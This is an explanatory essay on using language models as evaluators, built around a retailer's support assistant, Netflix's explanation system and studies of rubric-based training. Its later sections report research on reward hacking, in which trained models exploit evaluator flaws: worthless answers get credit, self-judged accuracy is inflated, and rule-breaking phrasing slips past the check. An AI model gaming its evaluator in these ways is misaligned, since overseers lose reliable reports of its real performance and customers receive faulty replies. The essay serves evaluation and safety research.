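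Evaluators caught wider claims more easily than more certain ones (0.383 against 0.262), and they reacted least when an edit removed a hedge (0.210). This is a concern for the retailer because removing a hedge turns "we may be able to refund you" into "we'll refund you". I expect evaluators to do better with a narrow criterion about promises than with overclaiming in science, and larger models may also do better than these seven, most of which are small or cheap. The retailer could test its own evaluator by taking 50 replies that pass, writing a harmless rewording of each and a version that now promises a late refund, and having the lawyer confirm which is which. It could then calculate S and R from the evaluator's results.

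Ordinary agreement tests can miss this weakness because superficial features often predict the labels. Chen and colleagues built simple predictors that chose between two answers using only features such as length and formatting. The predictors matched 55% to 67% of the labels in public test sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50% for random guessing. The retailer should check how well reply length alone predicts its staff's verdicts. If it predicts them well, the sample needs more short replies that fail and long replies that pass.

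An evaluator's verdict can also change when the output hasn't. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same 20 texts with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and had earlier received a low score. The researchers had picked that score at random. Seven of the eight gave lower marks when they saw the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell by 0.71 on a five-point scale, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. In one test, an instruction to disregard the note did not reduce the effect. If the retailer's assistant rewrites a failed reply, the evaluator should therefore judge the new version without seeing the old score.

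### A capable evaluator with the wrong question

An evaluator can also follow its instructions correctly and still produce a misleading result. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws a claim from an earlier version of the same study for this reason. In the study, teams of three AI agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. The study tested whether the other two agents would make more false statements (hallucinations) if they could read everything the booking agent wrote.

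An evaluator received six facts about the trip and had to flag any that an agent's output contradicted. In a later run of the study, the average share of flagged facts rose from 29% when the agents worked separately to 55% when they read each other's outputs. Rodrigues had interpreted a similar rise in the earlier version to mean that errors were spreading between agents.

An agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has noticed an error, but the evaluator flagged such sentences as contradictions. Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the saved outputs, this time separating wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it reported as someone else's.

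| Average share of facts per output | Agents worked separately | Agents read each other's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value stated as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Wrong value reported as someone else's | 14.8% | 36.9% |
| Any mention of a wrong value | 27.3% | 47.3% |

Nearly all of the rise came from agents reporting the error. Of 50 outputs by teammates who had read the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave only the correct destination. The original evaluator would have rewarded a team that did not mention the conflict.

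No person has yet checked these labels, and later results were less clear. In 40 new trials of each kind, the rate of wrong values that agents stated as their own fell by 5 percentage points when two evaluators had to agree on a label, but rose by 1.6 points when either one was enough. So Rodrigues has not shown that errors never spread. But the new evaluators reproduced most of the original rise when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value. A better model alone would therefore not have fixed the problem, which was that the instruction measured mentions instead of the adopted beliefs that the study was about.

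The retailer could easily make this mistake. Suppose a customer writes that a shop assistant promised her a refund on day 41, and the AI assistant replies, "You mention that a colleague promised you a refund. I can't confirm that, so I've passed your case to the store manager." An evaluator that looks for any mention of a promised late refund would fail this reply, which is probably the best one available. The criterion should prohibit only making or confirming such a promise. Staff grading the same replies would notice the false alarms, but only if the sample included replies to customers who report what someone else told them.

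### Errors that the evaluator and the assistant share

If the retailer's assistant and its evaluator run on the same model, the evaluator may show self-preference, meaning it rates its own model's outputs higher than their quality justifies.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven models and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it third, the result is +2. Writing good answers does not by itself raise a model's result, because all eight models rank the same text.

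All eight models favoured their own answers when ranking, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a rubric, the average was 1.26, and it fell by only 0.09 when the researchers revealed who wrote each answer. Hiding names therefore does little to prevent this bias, which may come from models responding to a familiar style. The bias also depends on the method of judging. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did, but scored them 0.75 points lower than the others did on a five-point scale. A retailer that uses pass marks could therefore see a different bias from one that compares replies. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whose rankings were more accurate.

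For some tasks, a program can check whether an evaluator's verdict is correct. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used yes-or-no criteria that could be checked this way, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test, and measured how often evaluators passed outputs on criteria they had failed. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, but it wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Most of the other 11 evaluators also favoured themselves on code, though far less. On simpler instructions, such as writing without commas, the effect was small and often statistically unclear.

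In medical conversations, where no program can check the answers, GPT-5 scored itself over 4 points higher out of 100 than a panel of five models did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals, and for criteria that describe a fault. The retailer's rules on injuries and late refunds are rather similar to these criteria, so the retailer should test those rules first.

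Other researchers think much of the evidence for self-preference can be explained by evaluators failing to recognise wrong answers. If a model can't solve a problem, it may write a wrong answer and later fail to see that the answer is wrong, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing an evaluator's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as the extra votes the evaluator gave its own wrong answers compared with the replacements. When they reran four earlier studies this way, about half of the results lost statistical significance. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports that apparent self-preference disappeared under controls.

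The models that Roytburg and colleagues tested are mostly old, and some self-preference survived their correction. Difficulty also doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's results on code. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5 still passed its own failures 7 to 15 times as often in three of the four groups, although the effect vanished in the easiest. I think self-preference is real in some models but raw comparisons often exaggerate it. The cause matters to the retailer because switching to a different evaluator model may fix self-preference but won't help with replies that every model finds hard to judge.

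The evaluator also needs to come from a different family than the model it judges, since favouritism extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four older families of open models, with no model judging its own text. Answers still received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. The text was more predictable to related judges, which statistically accounted for much of the effect.

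Training can link unrelated models in a similar way. If a supplier trains the retailer's assistant on replies written by the model that later serves as evaluator, the assistant may pick up patterns from those replies that the evaluator scores highly. Researchers call this preference leakage, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that it is stronger when the two models are more similar. The retailer should ask its supplier which models wrote the training data.

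Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluators marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same error. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the evaluator, especially those from the same company. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, reports that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company, and that more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in a third. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one per dataset. Some of those items may have been very hard, or the human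 labels may have been wrong.

Extra votes therefore add less than they seem to. If the errors of K votes have a correlation of ρ, the votes carry about as much information as K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent votes. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.7 when they asked the same MiniMax model repeatedly, so five votes were worth about 1.3 independent ones. With a small Qwen model, whose repeated errors were even more alike, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. A panel can still help, as Pombal and colleagues found when one of five model families reduced self-preference without removing it. Rao and Callison-Burch found correlated errors even between language models and the cheaper decision models, so combining the two brought only small gains.

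A shared error could harm the customer with the kettle. The assistant may wrongly tell her that she has no claim because the shop's 30-day window has passed. An evaluator with the same gap in its legal knowledge would pass the reply, and so might a second evaluator from another company. The lawyer is more likely to catch the error. Staff should therefore grade some replies that every evaluator passed, on subjects where a mistake would be serious.

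### Replacing the evaluator

Suppliers often update their models, and a new evaluator can change an assistant's score even when the assistant stays the same. The retailer's evaluator, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, flags 670 of 10,000 replies. If an upgrade raises those rates to 95% and 98%, the evaluator flags 190 bad replies and 196 good ones, and the failure rate on the dashboard drops from 6.7% to 3.9%. A manager could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in the assistant.

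The retailer can correct for this if it knows each evaluator's error rates:

true failure rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Both evaluators then give 2%. The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates, which staff have to measure again for the new model.

Upgrading the evaluator may not improve it, either. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen models of four sizes and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgements with known labels. Moving from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on a set designed to mislead evaluators. But the largest Qwen model was no better than the smallest on another set (77% against 78%), and no MiniMax release differed clearly from the one before it. No evaluator was the most accurate on every set. The newest MiniMax model also changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the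 researchers swapped the order of the two answers. They measured accuracy against labels rather than the effect on a target model's scores, and other upgrades may bring larger gains. Still, the retailer can't tell from a supplier's announcement of a better model whether it is better at spotting refund promises.

Before switching, the retailer should run the old and new evaluators on the same stored replies, compare the results with staff verdicts, and test both evaluators on the pairs that differ only in wording or only in meaning. It should also record the exact version behind each score. This can be hard because a model's name may be an alias that points to different versions over time. Rodrigues's records for the original trials, for instance, don't include the exact version of each model the agents ran on. The second premise can hold for a tested version of an evaluator, with tested criteria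 and familiar kinds of reply, but the retailer has to establish it again after each change.

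## Ways to align a model's outputs with an evaluator

An evaluator's verdict affects the assistant's outputs only if someone connects the two. If the retailer's evaluator marks a reply as a forbidden refund promise but the system only logs the verdict, the customer still gets the promise. The table lists six ways to do this, starting with the one that pushes the assistant least towards whatever the evaluator rewards.

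| Method | What it needs | What it changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a model or prompt | Stored customer messages | Which model or prompt runs | Switch back |
| Block failed replies | Verdicts before sending, and a fallback | Nothing in the assistant | Turn it off |
| Return criticism for a rewrite | The same, plus accurate reasons | Nothing in the assistant | Turn it off |
| Pick the best of several drafts | Several drafts and scores per message | Nothing in the assistant | Go back to one draft |
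| Rewrite the prompt automatically | Failed replies, and other messages for testing | The prompt's text | Restore the old prompt |
| Train on rubric rewards | Access to the model, hundreds or thousands of messages, specialised chips | The model's internal weights | Restore a saved copy |

Undoing a method doesn't recall the replies that customers have already read.

### Methods that don't retrain the model

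To choose between two prompts, the retailer runs the same stored messages through both, has the evaluator score the replies, and keeps the prompt with the better score. A small difference, such as pass rates of 96% and 97% on 500 replies each, could easily be due to chance. If the retailer is comparing models instead of prompts, the evaluator should be unrelated to all of them.

Blocking acts on each reply before it goes out. With the evaluator from the earlier example, blocking would cut the share of sent replies that are bad from 2% to about 0.2% (20 in 9,330). When a reply is blocked, the customer still needs an answer, so the retailer has to pass the customer's message to staff.

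A system can also add the evaluator's reason to the assistant's prompt and ask for another draft. A reason such as "Promises a refund on day 41" identifies what to fix, unlike a bare "fail". *ClinAlign* (2026) reports a related result in medicine. Without extra training, several models scored higher on the hard part of HealthBench when they could ask for rubric-based guidance while answering. HealthBench grades health conversations against criteria written by doctors.

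Each rewrite gives the evaluator another chance to miss a bad reply. If the assistant keeps rewording a promise of a late refund to the same customer, an evaluator that misses 10% of such promises would pass at least one of four drafts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), assuming its misses are independent. Misses usually aren't independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but the risk is still a good reason to limit retries and then hand the message to a person.

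The assistant can also write several drafts and have the evaluator pick the best. If half the assistant's drafts for a message would promise a late refund, a set of four will include at least one without that promise about 94% of the time. But the retailer pays for four drafts and four evaluations on every message, even though the first draft is fine for the great majority of them. The evaluator is also more likely to pick a draft it has overrated as the number of drafts grows.

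Automatic prompt rewriting changes the instructions a model follows for every reply. A language model reads the current prompt, a batch of failed replies and the evaluator's reasons, then proposes a new prompt. The system tries the new prompt on other messages, keeps it if the score rises, and repeats. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) groups several tools under this approach, including TextGrad, which uses written criticism instead of the numerical signal used in training, and GEPA, which keeps a pool of promising prompts instead of only the best one.

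The new prompt is ordinary text, so the head of support can read it before it goes live. She might find and delete "Always mention that exceptions may be possible", a line that remained only because the evaluator scores friendly replies higher. But a prompt only partly controls a model's outputs. The models that Choi and colleagues tested often broke rules that their prompts stated clearly.

### Netflix's recommendation explanations

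Kong and colleagues at Netflix combined blocking with rewriting and tested the system on tens of millions of members. The company's technology blog described it on 14 October 2026. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of that post, adds detail about the people involved.

The system's generator, a language model, writes one-sentence explanations of why a title is recommended, for example that a film is a warm holiday romance like one the member has already watched. During the tests it produced hundreds of thousands of these explanations a week, far more than people could read. An evaluator passes or fails each explanation on three mandatory criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential, and gives reasons for its decision. A "reflector" rewrites the evaluator's rubrics, and a "meta-judge" checks whether the evaluator's reasons match those that people gave.

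Netflix's writing experts began by defining the criteria, writing guidelines for human raters and inventing difficult examples. The guidelines also served as the evaluator's first rubrics. By the start of the online tests, raters had judged about 900 explanations and written a reason for every fail. About 54% failed, a much higher share than in ordinary output, because the team needed enough bad examples to tune and test the evaluator.

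In each round of rubric tuning, the evaluator grades these examples, and the reflector receives its mistakes and proposes a new rubric. A grade counts as a mistake if the verdict is wrong, or if the evaluator and the human rater both failed the explanation but for different reasons. After several rounds, the system keeps the rubric that scored best on a separate set of examples. The score gives catching bad explanations three times the weight it gives to each of the other two components, passing good explanations and failing bad ones for the right reason.

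An evaluator's wrong reasons matter here because the generator uses them to rewrite its output. If the retailer's evaluator rejected a refund promise for its curt tone, the verdict would be correct, but the assistant would probably make the promise more polite instead of removing it.

The meta-judge that checks the evaluator's reasons is also a language model, so Netflix tested it against people. Its judgments matched those of trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. Kong and colleagues point out that comparing two reasons is easier than judging an explanation. The meta-judge also belongs to the same model family as the evaluator, so the two may share some errors.

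Using reasons seems to have helped. Kong and colleagues compared their method with one that gave the reflector only the wrong verdicts, and repeated the comparison eight times, dividing the examples differently each time. Adding reasons helped the evaluator catch more bad explanations on two of the three criteria, though on one of these the evaluator also failed more good explanations. On the third, the original rubric already scored close to the maximum. FORSMILE reports that the blog post describes a difference on only one criterion, where tuning on verdicts alone made the rubric worse in every round.

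The live system returns a failed explanation to the generator with the evaluator's reason, up to three times. If the explanation still fails, Netflix drops it. More than 75% of explanations passed within this limit, and running the whole system cost a few thousand dollars a week. Netflix drops doubtful explanations because it would rather miss an opportunity than damage members' trust. The retailer can't withhold doubtful replies in the same way, because a customer with a burnt hand will notice if nobody responds.

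Netflix also used the evaluator to compare four candidate generator models on 1,000 explanations, allowing up to 12 rewrites in response to its criticism. The three stronger models got at least 80% of their possible improvement within three or four rewrites. The weakest model's explanations still passed less than half the time after 12 rewrites, so criticism could not make up for a weak generator. Netflix chose the strongest model.

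Each week during the tests, people graded about 300 explanations. The sample gave extra weight to newer titles and included explanations that had passed immediately, some that had passed after rewriting and some that the system had dropped. At least three people graded each explanation, and the majority verdict counted as correct. Netflix then required the evaluator to score no lower than two standard deviations below the average rater.

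Suppose three raters match the majority verdict 86%, 90% and 94% of the time. Their average is 90% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the evaluator must score 82%, two standard deviations below the average. If the raters match it 70%, 90% and 95% of the time, the required score drops to about 59%. The rule avoids penalizing the evaluator for cases that people also find hard, but one careless rater can greatly lower the required score.

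An evaluator that falls below the bar triggers another round of rubric tuning. A person must review and approve the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back. The evaluator stayed above the bar throughout the five-week test, so this retuning is still untested on the live service.

The weekly grading also exposed faults that the agreement figures did not show. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures. Others, according to FORSMILE, satisfied a criterion with a single empty adjective such as "exciting". When a fault recurred, experts revised the guidelines, which changed the raters' instructions and the evaluator's rubric together. This is an example of criteria drift in a working system, which Netflix found because people were still reading outputs.

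In an online test, Netflix showed explanations to some members using its mobile app and none to others. Viewing of titles that members had never watched before rose by a relative 0.2%, and the number of sessions in which a member successfully played something rose by 0.3%. Both results were statistically significant, and no member escalated a complaint about the explanations' quality. Because the comparison group saw no explanations, the test measures the value of the whole feature. To isolate the evaluator's contribution, Netflix would have needed a third group that received unchecked explanations. Kong and colleagues also don't report what share of the explanations that members saw would have failed human review.

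### How training on rubric rewards works

Kong and colleagues suggest using the same evaluator to train the generator. This requires turning its verdicts into a single number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that also handles criteria describing something undesirable, which have negative weights:

R = (Σ weights of desired criteria met + Σ weights of undesired criteria avoided) / Σ all weights

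The formula ignores the minus signs when adding, so R always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the retailer gives a weight of 5 to stating the 30-day window, 3 to explaining how to return goods, and −4 to promising a refund outside the window. The absolute values of the weights add up to 12. A reply that states the window and doesn't promise a late refund, but fails to explain how to return goods, earns (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. If the evaluator wrongly credits it with the explanation, the reward rises to 12/12, or 1, the same as for a complete reply.

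Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to change how the model behaves. The model drafts several replies to the same message, and the evaluator scores them. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-scoring drafts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over many messages, and nobody has to write an ideal reply to any of them. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm, compares each draft's reward with the average for all the drafts replying to the same message. Four drafts replying to a customer with a late return might score as follows.

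| Draft | Reward | Compared with the average (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| States the window, explains returns, no late promise | 12/12 = 1.00 | +0.25 |
| States the window, no late promise | 9/12 = 0.75 | 0 |
| States the window, explains returns, promises a late refund | 8/12 = 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Explains returns, no late promise | 7/12 = 0.58 | −0.17 |

Training on these scores discourages the last draft twice as strongly as the one that promises a late refund, although the retailer would much rather send the last draft. The refund criterion needs a weight below −8 to make every reply that promises a late refund score lower than every reply that doesn't, because the two desired criteria add up to 8. The model also learns nothing from the four drafts if they all make the same mistake and get the same reward.

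Training spreads its effects across the model's weights, so nobody can read those effects or remove just one. The retailer can restore an earlier copy of the assistant, but that also removes everything else the training taught. Training the assistant to say "30 days" would therefore be unwise, since the window might become 45 days at Christmas. The retailer could instead train it to check the order date and avoid unauthorised promises, and keep the number in the prompt.

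The judging itself can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run of 50 training steps that cost about $12 in evaluator fees, and *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) gives $1.60 to $2.20 for a run that trained a model to refuse harmful requests. Neither figure includes the cost of the computers that do the training.

### Measured gains from training

Reinforcement learning first did well on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, and cites work in which combining rubric rewards with program checks beat using either alone.

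Medicine has become a common area for testing these methods. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes how medical AI researchers first used rubrics only to grade models and then began training models with them. In an early example, *Rubrics as Rewards*, researchers at the data company Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

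On HealthBench, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on GPT-4o-mini's overall marks out of ten. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, so part of the gain could come from reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from its evaluator without getting better. Reward hacking explains the science results less well, because training on science rubrics brought a relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers.

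In the best version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single score instead of using the weighted formula. This avoided having to tune weights but made it harder to see why an answer got its score.

Specific criteria were important. A model trained on one fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than models trained on a separate rubric for each question. In a smaller experiment, the researchers held back 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing:

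| What the training scores came from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall marks, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

A model can apparently draft a good rubric if it has reliable source material. For the retailer, that would be the returns policy and some replies that the lawyer has approved. Expert editing can still help. ClinAlign reports better results from training on physician-edited rubrics than on the unedited drafts. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains a health assistant only on criteria that a panel of physicians strongly agreed on, such as when to refer someone to emergency care, because disputed criteria produce noisy rewards.

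Most of these gains still come from tests graded by language models. For example, *ConRub-Med* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to grade the hard part of HealthBench. It also trains each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to luck. Gains also depend on the starting model. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained three small models on general requests with GPT-4.1-mini as the evaluator, then used the closely related GPT-4.1 to grade them on five measures. The relative gains ranged from 4% to 69% for two older models, but only from 3% to 9% for a newer one that started with higher scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) also reports gains for three small models on general tests.

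A different evaluator is a better check than the one used in training, although the two may share some errors. In Autorubric's small training run, the average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then fell. A second evaluator graded fresh replies from before and after training, and its grades also suggested improvement, but the result was inconclusive.

*Safety as a Constraint* (Fagnan, 2026) provides the clearest result of this kind. Fagnan, who also worked on the Netflix paper, trained a large video streaming service's recommendation model to explain its suggestions. The explanations had to be faithful to the shows they mentioned and harmless to the viewer. The share that met all three of the study's criteria, which were written for this application, rose from 64.9% to 95.6% according to the evaluators that supplied the training rewards. An independent evaluator confirmed most of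 the gain, with a rise from 67.7% to 93.1%. A much larger general model did about as well as the recommendation model had before training.

Real users can provide another check. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a model that answers questions for search in the Chinese app WeChat, which its developers trained with a rubric evaluator that they kept updating. In an online comparison with the previous model, people searched more, spent longer and showed more signs of satisfaction, and the new model now handles all the traffic. The developers keep the exact figures confidential. Longer visits don't show that the answers met the criteria, since people may stay longer when an answer is unclear.

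Training a model on one requirement can make it worse at another. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, safety rewards cut the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from a Qwen model by about four-fifths. But after the same training, all 15 saved versions of a Llama model did worse than the original on a general test of helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpfulness made the Llama model more helpful than the original, but the Qwen model remained less helpful than before training. A retailer that trained only on its refund and injury rules might get an assistant that follows both but is little help with ordinary questions.

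## What happens when a model is optimised against an evaluator

If the retailer trains its assistant on an evaluator's scores, or uses them to choose prompts and replies, it relies on the third premise, that higher-scoring outputs meet the requirements better. This premise can fail even when the evaluator is accurate on ordinary replies, because optimisation changes which replies customers receive. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that scored well because the evaluator made a mistake. This can lead to reward hacking that isn't deliberate, since the model doesn't need any information about the evaluator's flaws.

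### How optimisation finds an evaluator's mistakes

In the earlier example, 200 of the retailer's 10,000 replies broke a rule, and the evaluator caught 180 of them. Suppose those 180 were blunt promises of a late refund, such as "We'll refund you", and the 20 it missed were soft ones, such as "I'm sure we can sort something out for you", which the lawyer also counts as promises. Training the model on the evaluator's verdicts removes the blunt promises, but the soft ones still get full marks. Customers keep asking for late refunds, so soft promises might rise from 20 to 300.

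| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that break a rule | 200 | 300 |
| Of those, flagged | 180 | 0 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 490 | 485 |
| Failure rate on the dashboard | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| True failure rate | 2% | 3% |

The dashboard shows an improvement even though the true failure rate has risen by half. Correcting for the evaluator's known error rates doesn't help, because the correction assumes that the evaluator still catches 90% of bad replies. Here the correction would give a failure rate slightly below zero.

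A model can only learn to exploit an evaluator's mistake if it happens to trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with a small model that solved maths problems and received an evaluator's verdict as its only reward. Some evaluators accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the evaluator accepted it, to estimate the number of undeserved rewards in each training step. In all 12 main runs where the model came to exploit a flaw, the first kind of answer it exploited was the one with the highest estimate. The kind that the evaluator accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

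The retailer could make the same calculation before training. Suppose the assistant writes "we can usually make an exception" in 3% of its drafts about late returns, and the evaluator passes 40% of those. With 256 drafts per step, that is about 3 undeserved rewards per step. If it writes "your refund is on its way" in 0.1% of drafts and the evaluator passes 90% of those, that is about 0.2 per step. Training would probably reinforce the first phrase sooner, although the evaluator is much worse at catching the second.

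Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of which evaluators the model would exploit. One evaluator judged 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from judged 93.3% correctly and was exploited in only one run. The more accurate evaluator accepted a single bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one.

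To get these results, Lyu and colleagues first trained the model to produce worthless answers of this kind more often, because it had done so only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Without that step, the model showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a worthless answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

Other errors arise without researchers planting them. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer primary-school maths questions, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those verdicts. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the model did not become more lenient, so training on its own verdicts caused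 the problem.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy can't be larger than the share of wrong answers, so hacking can widen the gap more when the model is weak. When the model could reason and started at 84% correct, the gap was only about 9 points. If a retailer's assistant gets 98% of replies right, the evaluator could overstate compliance by at most 2 points, provided training doesn't make the replies worse.

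### Training against a weak and a strong evaluator

The most detailed study of this problem in rubric-based training is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the reward formula in the previous section. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two ways a rising score can mislead. The evaluator may wrongly judge that an answer meets a criterion, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric itself omits something important.

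The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In each field, they trained the model once with a weak evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics but played no part in the training. On the model's answers from before this training, the weak evaluator agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong one agreed on 92% in both fields.

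They tracked the hacking with an exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the evaluator credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the new credits weigh 50 in total and the panel unanimously rejects credits weighing 20, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits shows what the model is learning at that point in training and leaves out what it could already do.

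| | Weak evaluator | Strong evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, the panel rejected about two thirds of what the model appeared to have just learned. A more capable target model didn't prevent this. With versions of Qwen at least two and four times as large, the medical rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

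Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The examples here are the retailer's.

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. A reply that explains how to print the label gets credit for "explains how to print the label and where to take the parcel".
- In 35%, the evaluator treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. "You're too late to return this" gets credit for stating the 30-day window.
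- In 29%, the evaluator matched the topic instead of the precise claim. A reply about exchanges gets credit for explaining returns.

The weak evaluator made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The retailer could therefore look for these errors in advance. Splitting the label criterion in two would deal with the first kind, while the second and third need test replies that nearly meet a criterion.

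HealthBench scores diverged in a similar way. The model trained with the weak evaluator improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong evaluator, the model reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. The hacked model lost about a fifth of its gain but still ended above its starting point.

All these comparisons rely on other language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field, using the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. Panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tests. The weak evaluator scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong evaluator scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel, so there is little reason to assume the panel is right when they disagree. Some of the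 apparent exploitation of the strong evaluator may be errors by the panel.

The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't show how well the panel judges answers from a model trained to score highly. The rise under the weak evaluator is harder to dismiss, since a panel that was simply too strict would have been too strict from the start.

Researchers can avoid some of this doubt by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the model began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus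 lowered it to 36.1, so reward hacking left the model worse than it was before training. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' account.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A better evaluator can't enforce requirements that are missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the untrained model with answers from the model trained by the strong evaluator. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

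On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had nearly tripled in length.

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. It is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead than to list what it should mention. A longer answer mentions more of the listed facts but also makes more claims that could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that they have shown only a correlation, because they didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

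However, the judges without the rubric still had five criteria, including conciseness, and instructions to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. With other instructions, they might have preferred the untrained model less often. The drop in the trained model's overall rating also varied with the questions, at 0.24 points on HealthBench's questions and 1.02 on the researchers' own test questions.

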